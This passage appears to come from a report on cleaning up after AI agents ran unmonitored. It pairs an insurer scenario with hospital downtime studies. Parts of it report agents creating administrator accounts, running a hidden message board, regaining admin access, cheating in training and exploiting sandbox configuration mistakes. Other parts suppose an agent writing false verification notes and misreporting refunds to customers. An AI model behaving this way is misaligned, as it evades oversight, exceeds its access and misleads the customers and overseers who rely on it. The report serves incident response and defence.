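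AI companies have used this kind of search to look for causes as well as victims. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used. OpenAI adjusted its monitors to recognise the behaviour in the July incident. When it ran them on old training records, it found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. Monitors adjusted this way may be much worse at finding other kinds of problem.

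Such searches can be expensive. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The insurer's 13 hours of review, by contrast, would cost about $400 in wages.

### Bringing the paper records back

Hospital staff can also make mistakes during reconciliation. The Swedish study of a 96-hour breakdown, *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, reports that transcription errors at this stage could have affected its data. *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* sorted 427 incidents by type and had to add a category for data entry during and after downtime because the existing ones didn't cover it. Only eight incidents were in the downtime group, so the study can't show how common these errors are.

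*Beirut Port Blast* describes a similar clean-up at a hospital whose record system stayed in use during the disaster. The hospital had fewer pre-printed wristbands than casualties, and some patients left before staff had recorded their details. Afterwards, staff had to reconcile several casualty lists. Nobody had planned how to correct the emergency department's electronic patient display, so the hospital assembled a group of clinicians and computer staff to do it.

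Pathology experts interviewed for *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* said that mix-ups and omissions become more likely when people retype information or nobody is clearly responsible for a handover. They wanted explicit rules for what to check and record each time. These are ten people's opinions about ordinary laboratory work, but the same conditions arise after an outage.

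The insurer's most expensive mistake would be paying the same refunds twice. In an eight-hour outage, clerks pay about 1,200 refunds, using form numbers as idempotency keys. The agent's held requests for the same refunds carry different keys, so the payment processor would treat them as new payments. If the insurer releases the queue without matching it to the forms, it could pay out another $96,000.

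Staff should match each form to the processor's list by its form number, then find the held request with the same policy number and charges and close it. Importing amounts from the processor's list avoids retyping them. A person should investigate any payment without a form or form without a payment. The claims manager should be responsible for this task until no unmatched items remain.

### Undoing what agents did

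An agent that ran unchecked may have changed more than the payment records, and a clean-up that reverses only the known damage can leave behind access that the next agent can use. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with material left over from earlier activity.

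The insurer should list everything its agent created or edited during the gap, including scheduled payments, changed addresses and notes. A false note that a customer has "passed identity checks" is especially dangerous because clerks and other agents may rely on it months later. If staff can't verify a change, they should restore the earlier value and keep a record of both values.

Models can also learn from what happens during an unchecked period. The research model behind the July incident had trained while agents could use the hidden message board, so rebuilding the service did not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI stopped training and using that model and others derived from it. In February, Anthropic had dealt with a smaller problem by discarding three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training and restarting from an earlier saved version. If the insurer uses customer conversations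 to train its assistant, or lets the assistant remember them, it should keep the unchecked ones out of training and memory until it has screened them.

### Telling people and ending the exemptions

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely involvement on 20 July and told the public the next day, long before it had finished investigating. The insurer may also have to act before its review is complete. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, so the legal team should hear about the gap on the first day.

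Customers need to know if the insurer sent their data to someone else, reversed a payment or gave them a wrong answer they may have acted on. If the agent wrongly told a customer that a refund had gone through, the customer may be relying on that money for rent. The insurer should tell affected customers what happened, what it has corrected and whom to call.

Finally, the insurer has to end the temporary measures it used during the outage. These may include telephone approval of large refunds, access for an outside contractor, an emergency login and a setting that lets some questions pass unscreened. Even if each had an expiry date, somebody who didn't set them up should try them all the next morning to confirm that they no longer work. The insurer then needs to change the emergency login's password and put fresh forms in the red binder.
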